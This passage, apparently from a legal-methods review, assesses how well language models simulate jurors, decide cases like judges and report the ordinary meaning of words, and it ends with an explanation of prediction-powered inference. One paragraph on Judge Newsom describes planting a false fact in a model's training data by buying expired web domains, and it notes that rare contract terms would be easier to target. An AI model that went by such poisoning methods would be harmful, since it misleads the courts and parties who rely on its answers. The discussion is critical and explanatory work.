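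The 2.03 is still a useful benchmark for a lawyer trying to predict individual jurors. It is the error from predicting the average human rating for everyone, regardless of background. All three models had larger errors, despite having each person's profile. But a lawyer would have to run a survey to learn the human average, and would then have less need of the model.

Absolute error also favours simulations that hide disagreement. A model that gave everyone the average human rating would have an error of 2.03, lower than the error of about 2.87 for a model that reproduced the full range of human ratings perfectly but could not match them to individuals. To learn whether a simulated jury resembles a real one, researchers should compare the distributions of simulated and human ratings for each version of the confession.

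### Where Claude went wrong

Claude's low ratings came almost entirely from two edited versions of George's confession. When the confession referred to "the other person" or left the name blank, people's average rating was about 6.3 and Claude's was about 1.9. When it named William or implicated him indirectly, people averaged about 5.9 and Claude 5.4. For the two edited versions, a randomly chosen person's rating would usually have been closer to the human average than Claude's was.

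Claude's explanations read these versions as a lawyer might. One said that George's statement provided "no evidence" linking William to the robbery because it did not name him. Most people evidently inferred that William was involved, since he was the only other defendant and was sitting beside George. The instructions had also told them to believe George. Courts have to decide whether editing a confession protects the other defendant, and Claude's answers would have wrongly suggested that jurors hardly notice the implication.

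Claude's simulated jurors also barely disagreed with one another. For the two edited versions, the standard deviation of Claude's ratings within each education group was between 0.2 and 0.7 points, while people's was between 2.2 and 2.7. In six answers Claude justified its caution with a phrase such as "as someone with higher education", but all six gave a rating of 2, close to what its less educated jurors gave.

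GPT-4.1's near-zero signed error may also hide mistakes, because it is averaged over all four versions and ratings that are too high for one can cancel ratings that are too low for another. When the confession named William, GPT-4.1 gave a 9 for all 46 Black jurors, all 33 with only a high-school diploma and all 64 in one income band. Harrington and Stillwell interpret this as evidence that identity determined the answer. A simpler explanation is that the model gave a 9 for nearly every juror, which would make many groups unanimous whatever their identity.

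The question's wording may have caused some of the differences. The scale's top value was "100% more likely", which strictly means twice as likely. Some people probably rated how likely William was to be guilty instead, so a model that took the words literally would disagree with them even if it understood the evidence the same way.

### Errors by group, and jurors from television

The next table gives the mean signed errors for some of the groups.

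| Group | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.18 | −2.16 | +0.98 |
| Men | −0.25 | −2.51 | +0.65 |
| White | −0.05 | −2.36 | +0.73 |
| Black | −0.35 | −2.44 | +0.82 |
| Asian | −0.36 | −2.57 | +0.44 |
| Hispanic | +0.47 | −1.96 | +1.21 |
| Democrats | +0.18 | −2.20 | +1.12 |
| Republicans | 0.00 | −2.38 | +0.63 |
| Income below $25,000 | −0.25 | −2.36 | +0.79 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | +0.08 | −2.24 | +0.75 |
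| High-school diploma | +0.06 | −2.49 | +1.15 |
| Graduate degree | +0.31 | −1.77 | +0.92 |

Harrington and Stillwell say that some models did worse at simulating people who were poor, less educated or from marginalised ethnic groups. The table gives little support for this. Claude's error was only 0.08 points larger for Black participants than for white ones, and 0.12 larger for the poorest than for the richest. Sampling error alone would often produce gaps of about 0.3. Claude's answers were noticeably closer to those of people with graduate degrees, which fits the earlier finding that models' ideas of reasonable amounts resemble those of graduates. But with so many comparisons, one such gap could be due to chance.

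The article also argues that the models exaggerate real differences between groups, but its figures on this point conflict. It gives Gemini's average rating as 6.82 for Republicans and 5.23 for Democrats, then a page later as 6.65 for Republicans and 6.82 for Democrats. While this conflict remains unresolved, the more reliable conclusion is that each model tended to err in one direction, too high or too low, for nearly everyone.

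Stereotypes were easier to see when the models invented the jurors. In an earlier stage, Harrington and Stillwell asked older versions of the models for panels of twenty people typical of an American federal jury pool. The models sometimes refused, and otherwise tended to produce colourful characters rather than ordinary people. One juror was 102 years old and worked as both a marine biologist and a DJ. Another was Michael Scott, the paper company manager from Scranton, Pennsylvania, in the television comedy *The Office*. The panels also had far too many artists, therapists and activists.

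The researchers then supplied census and employment statistics and discarded profiles that did not fit. The panels became more believable, as postal clerks and nursing assistants replaced more unusual occupations. But in informal tests, a Latina nurse was still likely to mention discrimination and a white veteran to stress law and order. A lawyer who checked only whether the panel matched the local population would miss these stereotyped responses. The researchers' later attempt to train an open model on the participants' answers seems more promising than adjusting the jurors' profiles.

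### When the defendant speaks

Lawyers might also use simulated jurors to decide whether a defendant should address the jury. Wu (2026) built a test called JuryBench to study this in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, two contrasting defendants for each, and an emotional statement for each defendant. A practising lawyer reviewed the cases and statements. Twelve simulated jurors, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, then judged every case with and without the statement. Wu repeated this with 20 models and reports 432,000 decisions, though the design as described would give 480,000.

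The statement left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. Fifteen of the 20 models became slightly harsher on average after reading it. On a 0-to-15 severity scale, the largest increase was 0.59 points, for Qwen3, and the largest decrease was 0.55, for Gemini 3 Flash. Some simulated jurors treated an apology as an admission, and some treated an emotional speech as inconsistent with the evidence. Human jurors can react in both ways, according to research that Wu cites.

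Wu compares the unchanged verdicts with research suggesting that most jurors make up their minds early in a trial, but the resemblance is superficial. A juror who hears the evidence and then the statement may stick to a first impression, whereas Wu compared separate answers from the model, one with the statement and one without. Some of the verdicts that did change may have changed by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro became more lenient in 7.4% of cases and harsher in 7.0%, much as it might if the statement had no effect and its verdicts varied at random. Running the same version twice would show how often verdicts change by chance.

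Two other results look more consistent. In nearly all the models, conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones. In most models, jurors were also more receptive to a defendant's statement when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. Both patterns agree with studies of real jurors, but the juror profiles may have strongly suggested them to the models. The profile of a liberal juror in the example Wu prints says she is "likely to emphasize defendant rights", so a model that treats her as lenient may only be following its instructions.

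JuryBench would be a good test of simulation if enough people also judged its cases, because the cases are new. Wu includes a human evaluation of a subset but otherwise compares the models with general findings about juries, which cannot show whether the models convict as often as people would.

### Simulated juries for sale

Several companies now sell simulated juries to trial lawyers. Schweitzer and Salerno (2025) compared the predictions of commercial AI jurors in two cases. A commentary published by the law firm Holland & Hart quotes their conclusion that the predictions differed widely from human decisions and differed "among each other and even within themselves".

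Disagreement between products is more worrying than disagreement within one, because running a product repeatedly won't remove it and a lawyer who buys only one product can't tell whether it is biased. Two companies could also get different answers from the same model, since each writes its own juror profiles and instructions.

Language models have predicted the results of some new experiments quite well. The Holland & Hart commentary, by a jury consultant, therefore goes too far in arguing that a model has nothing to draw on because almost nobody has written about how jurors will react to a particular new case. The consultant also thinks an experienced consultant's opinion is likely to be more reliable than a model's. That may be true, but *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes the evidence on consultants as mixed, with some studies questioning whether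 they predict jurors' leanings better than simple baseline methods.

Vendors have begun to publish their own tests. *The Future of Litigation Research* (Reeves and Yeykelis, 2026) describes a contest in Nashville between a human mock jury and software from Viewpoints.ai, the company Yeykelis runs. In the invented case, a woman sued a bar after falling from its mechanical bull and later breaking her leg in a crash with a drunk customer. The human jurors split 7 to 4 for the bar, and would have awarded a little over $50,000 if forced to award something. The company created 100 simulated jurors and combined them into 10,000 different juries. The most common result, in 23% of the juries, was a 7 to 5 split for the bar, with an award of $200,000.

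Reeves and Yeykelis call this a tie, though one award was nearly four times the other. The agreement on the verdict is also weak evidence. Even if the 11 people had voted independently, their split would be consistent with anything from 31% to 89% of the public favouring the bar. The 10,000 juries add little because they all reuse the same 100 simulated jurors. If 58% of those jurors favoured the bar, random groups of 12 would split 7 to 5 in its favour about 23% of the time. A better test would use dozens of cases and several human juries for each.

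The company's software took about a hundredth of the time and a tenth of the money, so lawyers may use it even if it is only moderately accurate. It can suggest which parts of a story jurors might find confusing, and lawyers can judge those suggestions without trusting the predicted vote. Another vendor, AnthroSim, tells customers in *For Law Firms & Trial Teams* to treat its results as hypotheses and "not as statistically predictive verdicts". Unlike a simulation, a mock trial lets lawyers practice presenting the case aloud, a benefit that Bloomberg Government's *How Litigators Can Use AI to Boost Preparation for Jury Trials* describes as irreplaceable.

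### Witnesses, stakes and discussion

In October 2025 the University of North Carolina (UNC) staged a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the case, which law professor Joseph Kennedy adapted from one where he had defended a teenager. A Black 17-year-old had stood near a white student while someone else demanded the student's money. The prosecution said he had helped by intimidating the victim, but he said he had known nothing about the robbery.

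Law students played the lawyers and witnesses live, but the models received only a transcript. The student who prosecuted told Cade, in *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*, that she had found herself watching her tone of voice and body language as she would in front of people, though neither could have influenced this jury. Reeves and Yeykelis say that their software can process video of witnesses, but their article does not test whether its assessments of a witness's manner match people's. In Sun and colleagues' study, the students and the models both read a transcript, so the comparison was fair, but neither group had to decide whether a witness looked honest.

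The UNC models discussed the case for nearly 13 minutes. ChatGPT's initial answer leaned towards conviction, Claude's favoured acquittal and Grok's was undecided. After reading one another's arguments, all three voted not guilty because the evidence did not prove that the defendant had shared the robber's intent. In the real case, a judge sitting without a jury convicted the defendant and an appeals court upheld the conviction, so the outcome does not show how the models compare with a jury. Kennedy thinks that human decision-makers would often convict on these facts, but nobody tested this by giving the transcript to mock jurors.

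The acquittal resembles the cautious verdicts in Sun and colleagues' study. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that discussed the trial, noticed that models had reported confidence scores of about 0.55 while calling themselves undecided. Kotzen said that if 0.55 was the probability of guilt, the right verdict was not guilty. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the same panel, was struck that the models exchanged legal arguments, whereas she would expect jurors to compare the case with their own lives and remember how they made decisions at 15.

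Mock jurors may be readier to convict than real jurors because they have nothing at stake. If so, the models' higher threshold for conviction could be closer to a real jury's than the students' was, but the mock-juror data cannot show whether this is true.

The effect of discussion is easier to study. Sun and colleagues, Harrington and Stillwell, and Wu collected separate answers from individual simulated jurors. The UNC models deliberated, but one conversation cannot show whether ChatGPT changed its answer because of a good argument or because it was outnumbered. The 509 mock juries in Phoenix would be a better comparison, because those jurors recorded their opinions before and after talking. Researchers could give the same 15 injury cases to groups of simulated jurors and see whether discussion raises their awards as sharply as it raised people's. They would also need some new cases, because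 the Phoenix results have been public for more than two decades and may be in the models' training data.

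## Models in the judge's place and as a guide to ordinary meaning

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok exchanged legal arguments when they sat as a jury in North Carolina, so they might be better suited to a judge's job. A court could use a language model to decide a case as a judge would, or to help a human judge find out what ordinary people take a word to mean. Doing well at one is little evidence of doing well at the other, because only the judge's job requires knowing the law.

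### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested whether a model decides cases as judges do. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. The case closely follows a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the appeal depended on whether aiding a war crime requires help "specifically directed" at the crime.

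Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants read a precedent that did not require specific direction, which supported affirming the conviction, and others read one that did, which supported reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later helped lead a reconciliation commission or a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His character was not supposed to affect the legal answer.

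Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The trial judgment was too long for the model to process in full, so the model worked from a summary it had written. The table shows the percentage of decisions that upheld the conviction, reconstructed from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
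| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly and disregards sympathy, as the students did. The precedent did influence the model, but less than this conclusion suggests. When the precedent supported reversal, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction 76% of the time. Its decisions agreed with the precedent in 61% of all runs, compared with about 66% for the students and 42% for the judges. A program that always upheld the conviction would have scored 50%. (The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so departing from one was not necessarily a legal error.)

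Sympathy influenced the judges mainly when the precedent supported the conviction. In those cases, four of ten judges upheld the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, and all seven upheld that of the unsympathetic one. The judges also upheld convictions more often when the precedent went against the conviction than when it supported it, which is hard to explain except as chance in a small sample.

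Nobody in any group mentioned sympathy when explaining a decision. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges. Three judges gave reasons that contradicted their votes, which the model never did. Posner and Saran suspect that models have learned the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply rules. Published opinions describe judging the same way, so training a model on more of them would probably not teach it what else influences judges.

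Posner and Saran also tried newer models, some of which could read the full documents. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were about 59 percentage points from the judges' on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. A model that followed the precedent every time would be about 58 points away, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed it almost every time. Only GPT-4.1 was closer to the judges than to the students, and its results depended heavily on the temperature setting. At 1.0 it was 7 points from the judges on average, but at 0.7 it was 25 points away and tended to decide against the precedent.

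### A car accident and a cap on damages

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case than an international war-crimes appeal. Klerman and Spamann had already put the same dispute to 61 federal judges. Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a crash while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the judge must choose which state's law applies.

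A court in Wyoming follows a rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened, while a court in South Dakota follows a standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both friends lived.

GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also did so every time. The judges followed it 52% of the time, or 61% if all eight versions of the case are weighted equally, as they were for GPT-5. Sympathy for one side had no significant effect on the judges, but many seem to have disliked the cap. The published percentages imply that about 23 of 33 judges followed the law when it gave Parker full compensation, but only 9 of 28 did when it required the cap.

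Some of the judges who avoided the cap may not have made a mistake, because South Dakota's standard gives a judge some discretion. GPT-5's perfect score there therefore partly measures agreement with the experimenters' reading of the standard. Wyoming's rule leaves much less room for argument. GPT-4o, the older model, tended to avoid the cap as the judges did, so in this respect GPT-5 follows rules better but resembles real judges less.

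### Applying the law and predicting judges

The difference matters to anyone using a model to predict a ruling. Suppose Parker's lawyer is considering a settlement in a case where the law requires the cap. GPT-5 would apply the cap every time, so a lawyer relying on it would expect $250,000. If real judges behaved like the 28 in the experiment, the average award would be about $590,000. GPT-5's answer is right for a court that wants the rule applied, but as a prediction it would be about $340,000 too low.

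Asking for a forecast instead of a decision did not help in the war-crimes case. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction in each of four versions of the case. It answered 18 for three versions and 17 for the fourth. The average forecast of 71% is close to the 74% of real judges who upheld the conviction, but the real rate ranged from 40% to 100% across the versions, while the forecast hardly changed.

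Instructions to behave more like a judge also failed. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account because real judges do, it mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges respond to morality and policy as well as to formal rules. GPT-4o still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction, and used policy arguments to defend the precedent.

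Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students and few people think students make better judges. This does not follow, because students could be better at applying a precedent and worse at the rest of the job. Both experiments also supplied the facts, so they did not test the social skills that, according to Paar (2026), judges need for fact-finding and AI lacks.

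A more persuasive argument is that judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad result that its authors did not intend, which a model that always applies the rule cannot do. Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes that mechanical rules resolve, with human judges reviewing the results. Even there, the model would replace a judge's knowledge of law, and its decisions would not show what ordinary people think of the rule or the result.

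### The same case with a different question

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect a model's answers. In one variation, Posner and Saran kept the case materials the same but asked GPT-4o to assess as a legal scholar whether the trial court had been correct, instead of deciding the war-crimes appeal as a judge. The model now disagreed with the conviction much more often when the precedent supported reversal, and the defendant's character, which had made no significant difference before, affected its answers.

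According to the article, with the new prompt GPT-4o was more likely to agree with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic. The judges did the opposite, yet Posner and Saran describe the new prompt as bringing the model closer to them. Whichever way the effect ran, a lawyer could ask the model both questions and show the court only the more helpful answer.

Other studies summarised in *Silicon Formalism* found similar problems. Choi reports that models are highly sensitive to phrasing and often disagree with each other. Waldon and colleagues found that slight changes in wording often produced very different answers to legal questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of hypothetical disputes. They repeated each question word for word at a temperature of 0, and some models still gave inconsistent answers to up to half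 of the questions.

Those are old models, and GPT-5 was perfectly consistent about the car accident, but that case was designed to have a single correct answer. A model could be consistent when the law is clear and still give different answers from one run to the next when the arguments are evenly balanced, which is when a judge would most want help.

### A trampoline in the ground

Judge Kevin Newsom raised the other use of models, as a guide to ordinary meaning, in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, decided the case in May 2024. James Snell had installed a ground-level trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden edge. After a child's injury led to a claim against him, he wanted his insurer to cover it. The two sides disagreed about whether the installation counted as "landscaping",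 which the policy did not define.

Newsom consulted several dictionaries and could not find a single test that worked. Some definitions required a change to plants, which would exclude a path. Others required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement. He had once done that and thought of it as landscaping. Photographs of Snell's trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not say why and did not want to rely on instinct.

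Newsom and a clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer described it as changing the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with paths and fences among the examples. Newsom liked the answer because it matched his own sense of the word. When they asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT's answer was yes, it "can be considered a part of landscaping". The answer from Google's Bard was that it depended on the definition and was ultimately a matter of opinion.

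None of this affected the result, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did not install recreational equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy. Newsom agreed with the court's decision against Snell and wrote separately to suggest that judges consider models as one aid among several.

ChatGPT's "yes" gives little information about how many people would call the trampoline landscaping. The trampoline "can be considered" landscaping even if only one person in ten would call it that. Bard's answer comes closer to reflecting disagreement, but it doesn't indicate how many people would take each side.

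Newsom later thought he should have asked only for the general meaning, because models are best used to describe how people use words, as a dictionary does. The judge must then apply the definition, which can be the harder step. A definition from ChatGPT could mislead a judge just as the dictionary definition of "vehicle" misled judges about the baby carrier in Tobia's experiment. The question about the trampoline was closer to what the court needed to know, provided that the judge asked how many people would agree.

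### Thirty answers about a robbery

Newsom tried again that September in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), also before the Eleventh Circuit. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery. Sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court had earlier held that pointing a gun could be enough. Newsom followed those decisions but thought they were wrong.

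He pointed out that dictionaries define words separately, which does not always explain a phrase. Nobody could work out what "white noise" means from the definitions of "white" and "noise". Models learn from words in context, so he thought they might do better with phrases such as "physically restrained".

When Newsom put the same question to Claude twice, the second answer differed slightly, which unsettled him. He therefore asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?", ten times each, starting a new chat every time. The answers varied in length and in their examples, but as he read them, they all required tangible force, applied either by direct contact with the body or with a device or instrument.

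At least one difference was substantive. One of Claude's answers included blocking someone's path, which requires neither contact nor a device. Judge Robin Rosenbaum's separate opinion in *Deleon* mentions another appeals court that upheld the longer sentence where robbers had pointed guns at their victims and blocked one victim's way. Whether a judge consulting Claude found support for that ruling might have depended on which answer the judge happened to receive.

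Newsom came to see the variation as an advantage. He reasoned that if he asked every American what the phrase meant, their answers would also differ slightly around a common core. But repeated answers from one model differ only by chance, as Posner and Saran point out about their own runs, so they do not show how much people differ.

### What one answer cannot tell a judge

Newsom recognised that a single answer hides how uncertain a model is. He mentioned a suggestion by the researchers Engel and McAdams to ask the same question many times and count how often the answer is, for example, that the trampoline is landscaping.

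If a model answers "yes" once, the 95% confidence interval for how often it would give that answer runs from 2.5% to 100%. If it answers "yes" ten times in a row, the interval runs from 69% to 100%. Repeating the question therefore gives a better estimate of the model's rate, but neither interval estimates the share of people who would answer "yes". If 55% of people would call the trampoline landscaping, a model might still call it that every time. Learning how the model's rate relates to the public's requires answers from people.

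Newsom's thirty definitions of "physically restrained" are even further from such a figure. The court had to decide whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has physically restrained her. Newsom did not ask the models that question, because he thinks models should define words and judges should apply them. But federal appeals courts have split roughly evenly over whether pointing a gun is enough on its own, and thirty similar definitions cannot show whether ordinary people are just as divided.

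### A dog in a hot car

In *Ross*, a judge used ChatGPT to show what is common knowledge rather than what a word means. The trial court had convicted Niya Ross of animal cruelty for leaving her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for over an hour on a 98-degree day with the windows slightly open. The prosecution had no evidence of the temperature inside the car or of heat-related distress in the dog, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Niya ROSS, Appellant, v. UNITED STATES, Appellee*. In *Ross v United States*, Shanker, Howard and Deahl (2025) of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals had to decide whether common knowledge could make up for the missing evidence.

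Judge Shanker, writing for the court, said it could not. The government had to prove its case "with evidence, not with appeals to common knowledge". Judge Deahl dissented. According to the National Law Review, he asked ChatGPT whether 80 minutes in such heat would, beyond a reasonable doubt, create a "plain and strong likelihood" of harm to a dog. Its answer was yes, with a long explanation.

Deahl also tested ChatGPT on an earlier case, *Long*, about whether a car was worth more than $1,000. ChatGPT answered that it probably was, but that proof beyond a reasonable doubt would depend on other factors, much as the court had reasoned. Law360's *District Of Columbia Judges Debate AI In Opinion Nixing Animal Cruelty Conviction* (2025) reports that ChatGPT also distinguished leaving a dog in a hot car from leaving one outside on a cold day. These comparisons are useful because they check whether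 ChatGPT simply answers yes to everything, which would make its answers worthless as evidence.

They still do not show that the danger is common knowledge. Deahl asked whether the dog was at risk, not how many people would know that it was. A model could have learned the answer from veterinary advice that many people have never read. The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study also tended to show more knowledge than the people they imitated, so a model's correct answer is weak evidence of common knowledge.

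A better question would not have resolved the judges' disagreement either. Even if a survey found that 99% of people thought the car was dangerous, Shanker's objection would remain, because the law required evidence about this particular car and dog. Howard, who agreed with the result, wrote separately about the benefits and risks of judges using AI.

### Whether models learn from ordinary language

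Newsom's main argument for models is that they learn from ordinary language. He notes that GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on more than 400 billion words, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. According to Posner and Saran, Waldon and colleagues reply that this text does not reflect natural, ordinary language, so the models are poorly suited to legal interpretation.

One of Newsom's examples supports the critics. When he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it described only a sled. In parts of the American South the word also means a knitted cap, and Newsom's court hears cases from three southern states. He accepts that models may also miss the speech of poorer communities that write less online. He replies that dictionaries rely heavily on written sources too, which is true but does not show that models are any better.

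The age of a text creates another difficulty. Judges generally give a statute's words the meaning they had when the legislature adopted it, whether in 1868 or 1964, but much of a model's training text comes from the internet. Newsom hopes that engineers will find a way to limit a question to a particular period.

Newsom is less worried that someone might rig the training data, and finds it almost inconceivable that anyone could add enough text to change a model's answer. But a speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* described research by Google scientists suggesting that spending $60 on expired web domains could be enough to plant a false fact. Newsom is probably right about a common word like "landscaping", which appears in vast amounts of text. It would be easier to change a model's answer about a rare technical term in a valuable contract, though a party would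 have to add the text before the model's training ended.

Arbel and the law professor David Hoffman have made the fullest case for using models to interpret contracts. Posner and Saran describe one example, in which Arbel and Hoffman compared phrases by converting them into lists of numbers that represent their meanings. By this measure, "heavy rainfall" was closer to an insurance policy's use of "flood" than "burst pipe" was. This is a clever way to rank possible readings, but it measures how closely phrases are related, and related phrases can mean different things. Heavy rainfall, for example, can cause a flood but is not itself a flood. The distance between two phrases also does not show how many policyholders would expect cover for either.

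Arbel and Hoffman recognise that the wording of a prompt can change a model's answer. Newsom, citing them, recommends trying several prompts, reporting the range of results and asking models how confident they are. This would show whether an answer is stable, but a stable answer could still be wrong about how the public understands the words. Newsom also argues that models are cheap to use, while surveying ordinary people is "wildly impractical" for judges and lawyers. Surveys are often impractical, but Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz surveyed people about the wording in five real contract disputes.

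Some direct evidence suggests that models can match people on word meanings. Engel and McAdams asked GPT whether various objects count as vehicles under the rule banning vehicles from a park, and its answers agreed reasonably well with people's. Posner and Saran complain that studies of this kind often don't explain what "reasonably" means. For a court, it would have to mean that the model was right about the objects people disagree about, such as canoes.

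Newsom describes the models as an auxiliary tool and says that no judge should mechanically apply their answers. The public could easily lose sight of that limit, as a later case shows. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, commented on a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI to help with parts of a case on Texas election law. The court was not sure whether that was the case under appeal. In its opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not come to believe that judges outsource their decisions. Newsom had printed his questions and the chatbots' answers in his opinions, so readers could see what he had asked and how little he relied on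 the answers.

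## Checking and correcting a model with human answers

Only human answers can show whether ordinary people would answer as a chatbot does, so printing the chatbot's answers, as Newsom did, is not enough. A researcher can validate a model by comparing its answers with people's on some questions before relying on it for others. The researcher can instead survey people on the disputed question itself and use their answers to correct the model's.

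### What a validation has to match

Suppose a lawyer wants a model to estimate how many adults in a state would blame a shopkeeper who left a floor wet for ten minutes. The lawyer should validate the model against answers from adults in that state, not university students, and on questions about carelessness, not politics. The validation must use the same model version, instructions and settings as the estimate. Harrington and Stillwell warn that versions they tried in 2025 are no longer available through the usual interfaces, and that later ones may behave differently. A version that a lawyer validates at the start of a lawsuit could therefore be unavailable by the trial.

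A model can also pass one test and fail another. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared models with people on shopping decisions. The models came close to the average quantity people would buy, but no model predicted the full range of quantities better than a simple baseline that ignored the differences between scenarios.

A model that correctly predicts the direction of an effect may still fail to predict who reacts more strongly. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o three foreign-policy experiments, and it correctly classified the overall effect on individuals in all three. They then made 108 checks on whether people with particular traits reacted more strongly than others. The model agreed with the human data in 91 checks (84%), but in all 91 neither showed a significant difference, so it never matched the human data where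 a trait did matter. A lawyer who saw only the 84% agreement could easily mistake it for evidence that the model can predict which jurors a fact would sway.

### Why success may not carry over

*This human study did not involve human subjects* explains why a model that does well on tested questions may not do well on untested ones. The model's training data may have included material about the tested questions. Its errors may also be related to whatever the researcher is studying. If a model slightly overstates how harshly women judge the shopkeeper and slightly understates how harshly men do, its overall average could be exactly right even though its answers show a false difference between the sexes. In one demonstration the article describes, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet 95% confidence intervals based on its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

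How well a model matches human answers also depends on the subject. The same article describes a study by Cui and others of 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. For socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the rate fell from 77% to 42%. A model's success in product-injury cases would therefore be a poor reason to trust it about workplace discrimination.

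A researcher can generalise from a model's error on a sample of questions if the full set is defined in advance and the sample is random. For the wet floor, the set might be 120 stories that vary the time, the warning sign, the type of shop and the weather. If the researcher surveys people about 30 of these, chosen at random, the model's average error on the 30 is a fair estimate of its average error on all 120, even if it has memorised some of them. But the estimate doesn't apply to stories outside the set, such as one about oil in a car park, and the model's error on the story that matches the lawsuit could be among its largest.

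Without human answers to the disputed question, no calculation can separate the model's bias from public opinion. If a model estimates 60%, the true figure could be 50% or 70%, and the output would look the same. Suppose that on similar questions the model was 8 points too high on average, and that its bias varied around that average with a standard deviation of 6 points. Subtracting 8 from its next answer would cut the typical error from 10 points to 6, because the correction removes the average bias but not its variation from question to question.

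Even that improvement depends on the new question resembling the old ones. Lawsuits tend to involve unusual facts or questions that divide people, so a disputed question is rarely a random draw from any set researchers have tested.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method that uses a small human survey to remove a model's bias on the question at issue. It has four steps:

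1. The researcher takes a large file of profiles that represents the population, such as census records showing age, sex and education, and has the model answer as each person.
2. The researcher puts the same question to a small random sample of real people from that population.
3. The model answers as each of those people too.
4. The researcher averages the gaps between the human and model answers in the small sample, and adds the result to the model's average from the large file.

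With N profiles in the file and n people in the survey, the formula is:

estimate = average model answer (N profiles) + average of (human answer − model answer) (n people)

Suppose the model answers as 10,000 adults, and 60% of its answers blame the shopkeeper. In a survey of 200 people, 51% blame him, while 62% of the model's answers for the same people do. The survey figure is 11 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 11 = 49%. If the model's rate of blame had been 20 points higher in both groups, its figures would have been 80% and 82%, the difference would have been 31 points, and the estimate would still be 49%.

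The estimate is 2 points below the survey's own result because the model was slightly harsher when answering for the 200 people than for the population. This suggests that the survey happened to include too many people of the kind who blame shopkeepers. Whether adjusting for it helps depends on how well the model predicts which people those are. The variance of the estimate is:

variance = Var(model) / N + Var(human − model) / n

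The first term is close to zero when the file is large. The second is smaller than the variance of an ordinary survey, Var(human) / n, only if the gaps vary less than the human answers do. If the correlation between individual human and model answers is 0.3, the gaps vary more. The correction would still remove the model's bias, but the standard error in the example would be 4.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the survey alone.

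Researchers solve this by giving the model a weight, w:

estimate = human average + w × (model average for the N profiles − model average for the n people)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 gives the survey alone. If r is the correlation between individual human and model answers, the best weight with a large file is r multiplied by the ratio of the human standard deviation to the model's. The variance then becomes:

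variance = (1 − r²) × Var(human) / n

The number of people needed for a given precision therefore falls by a fraction r². In the example, a correlation of 0.3 gives a weight of about 0.3, an estimate of 50.4% and a standard error of 3.4 points. The table shows how many people a researcher would need to match the precision of a random survey of 400 people, if human and model answers vary equally.

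| Correlation between individual answers | People needed, best weight | People needed, weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 396 | 720 |
| 0.3 | 364 | 560 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 204 | 240 |
| 0.9 | 76 | 80 |

The saving is 9% at a correlation of 0.3 and 49% at 0.7. If each respondent costs $5, a correlation of 0.3 saves $180 on a survey of 400 people. That would pay for only a few minutes of an expert's time explaining the method in court.

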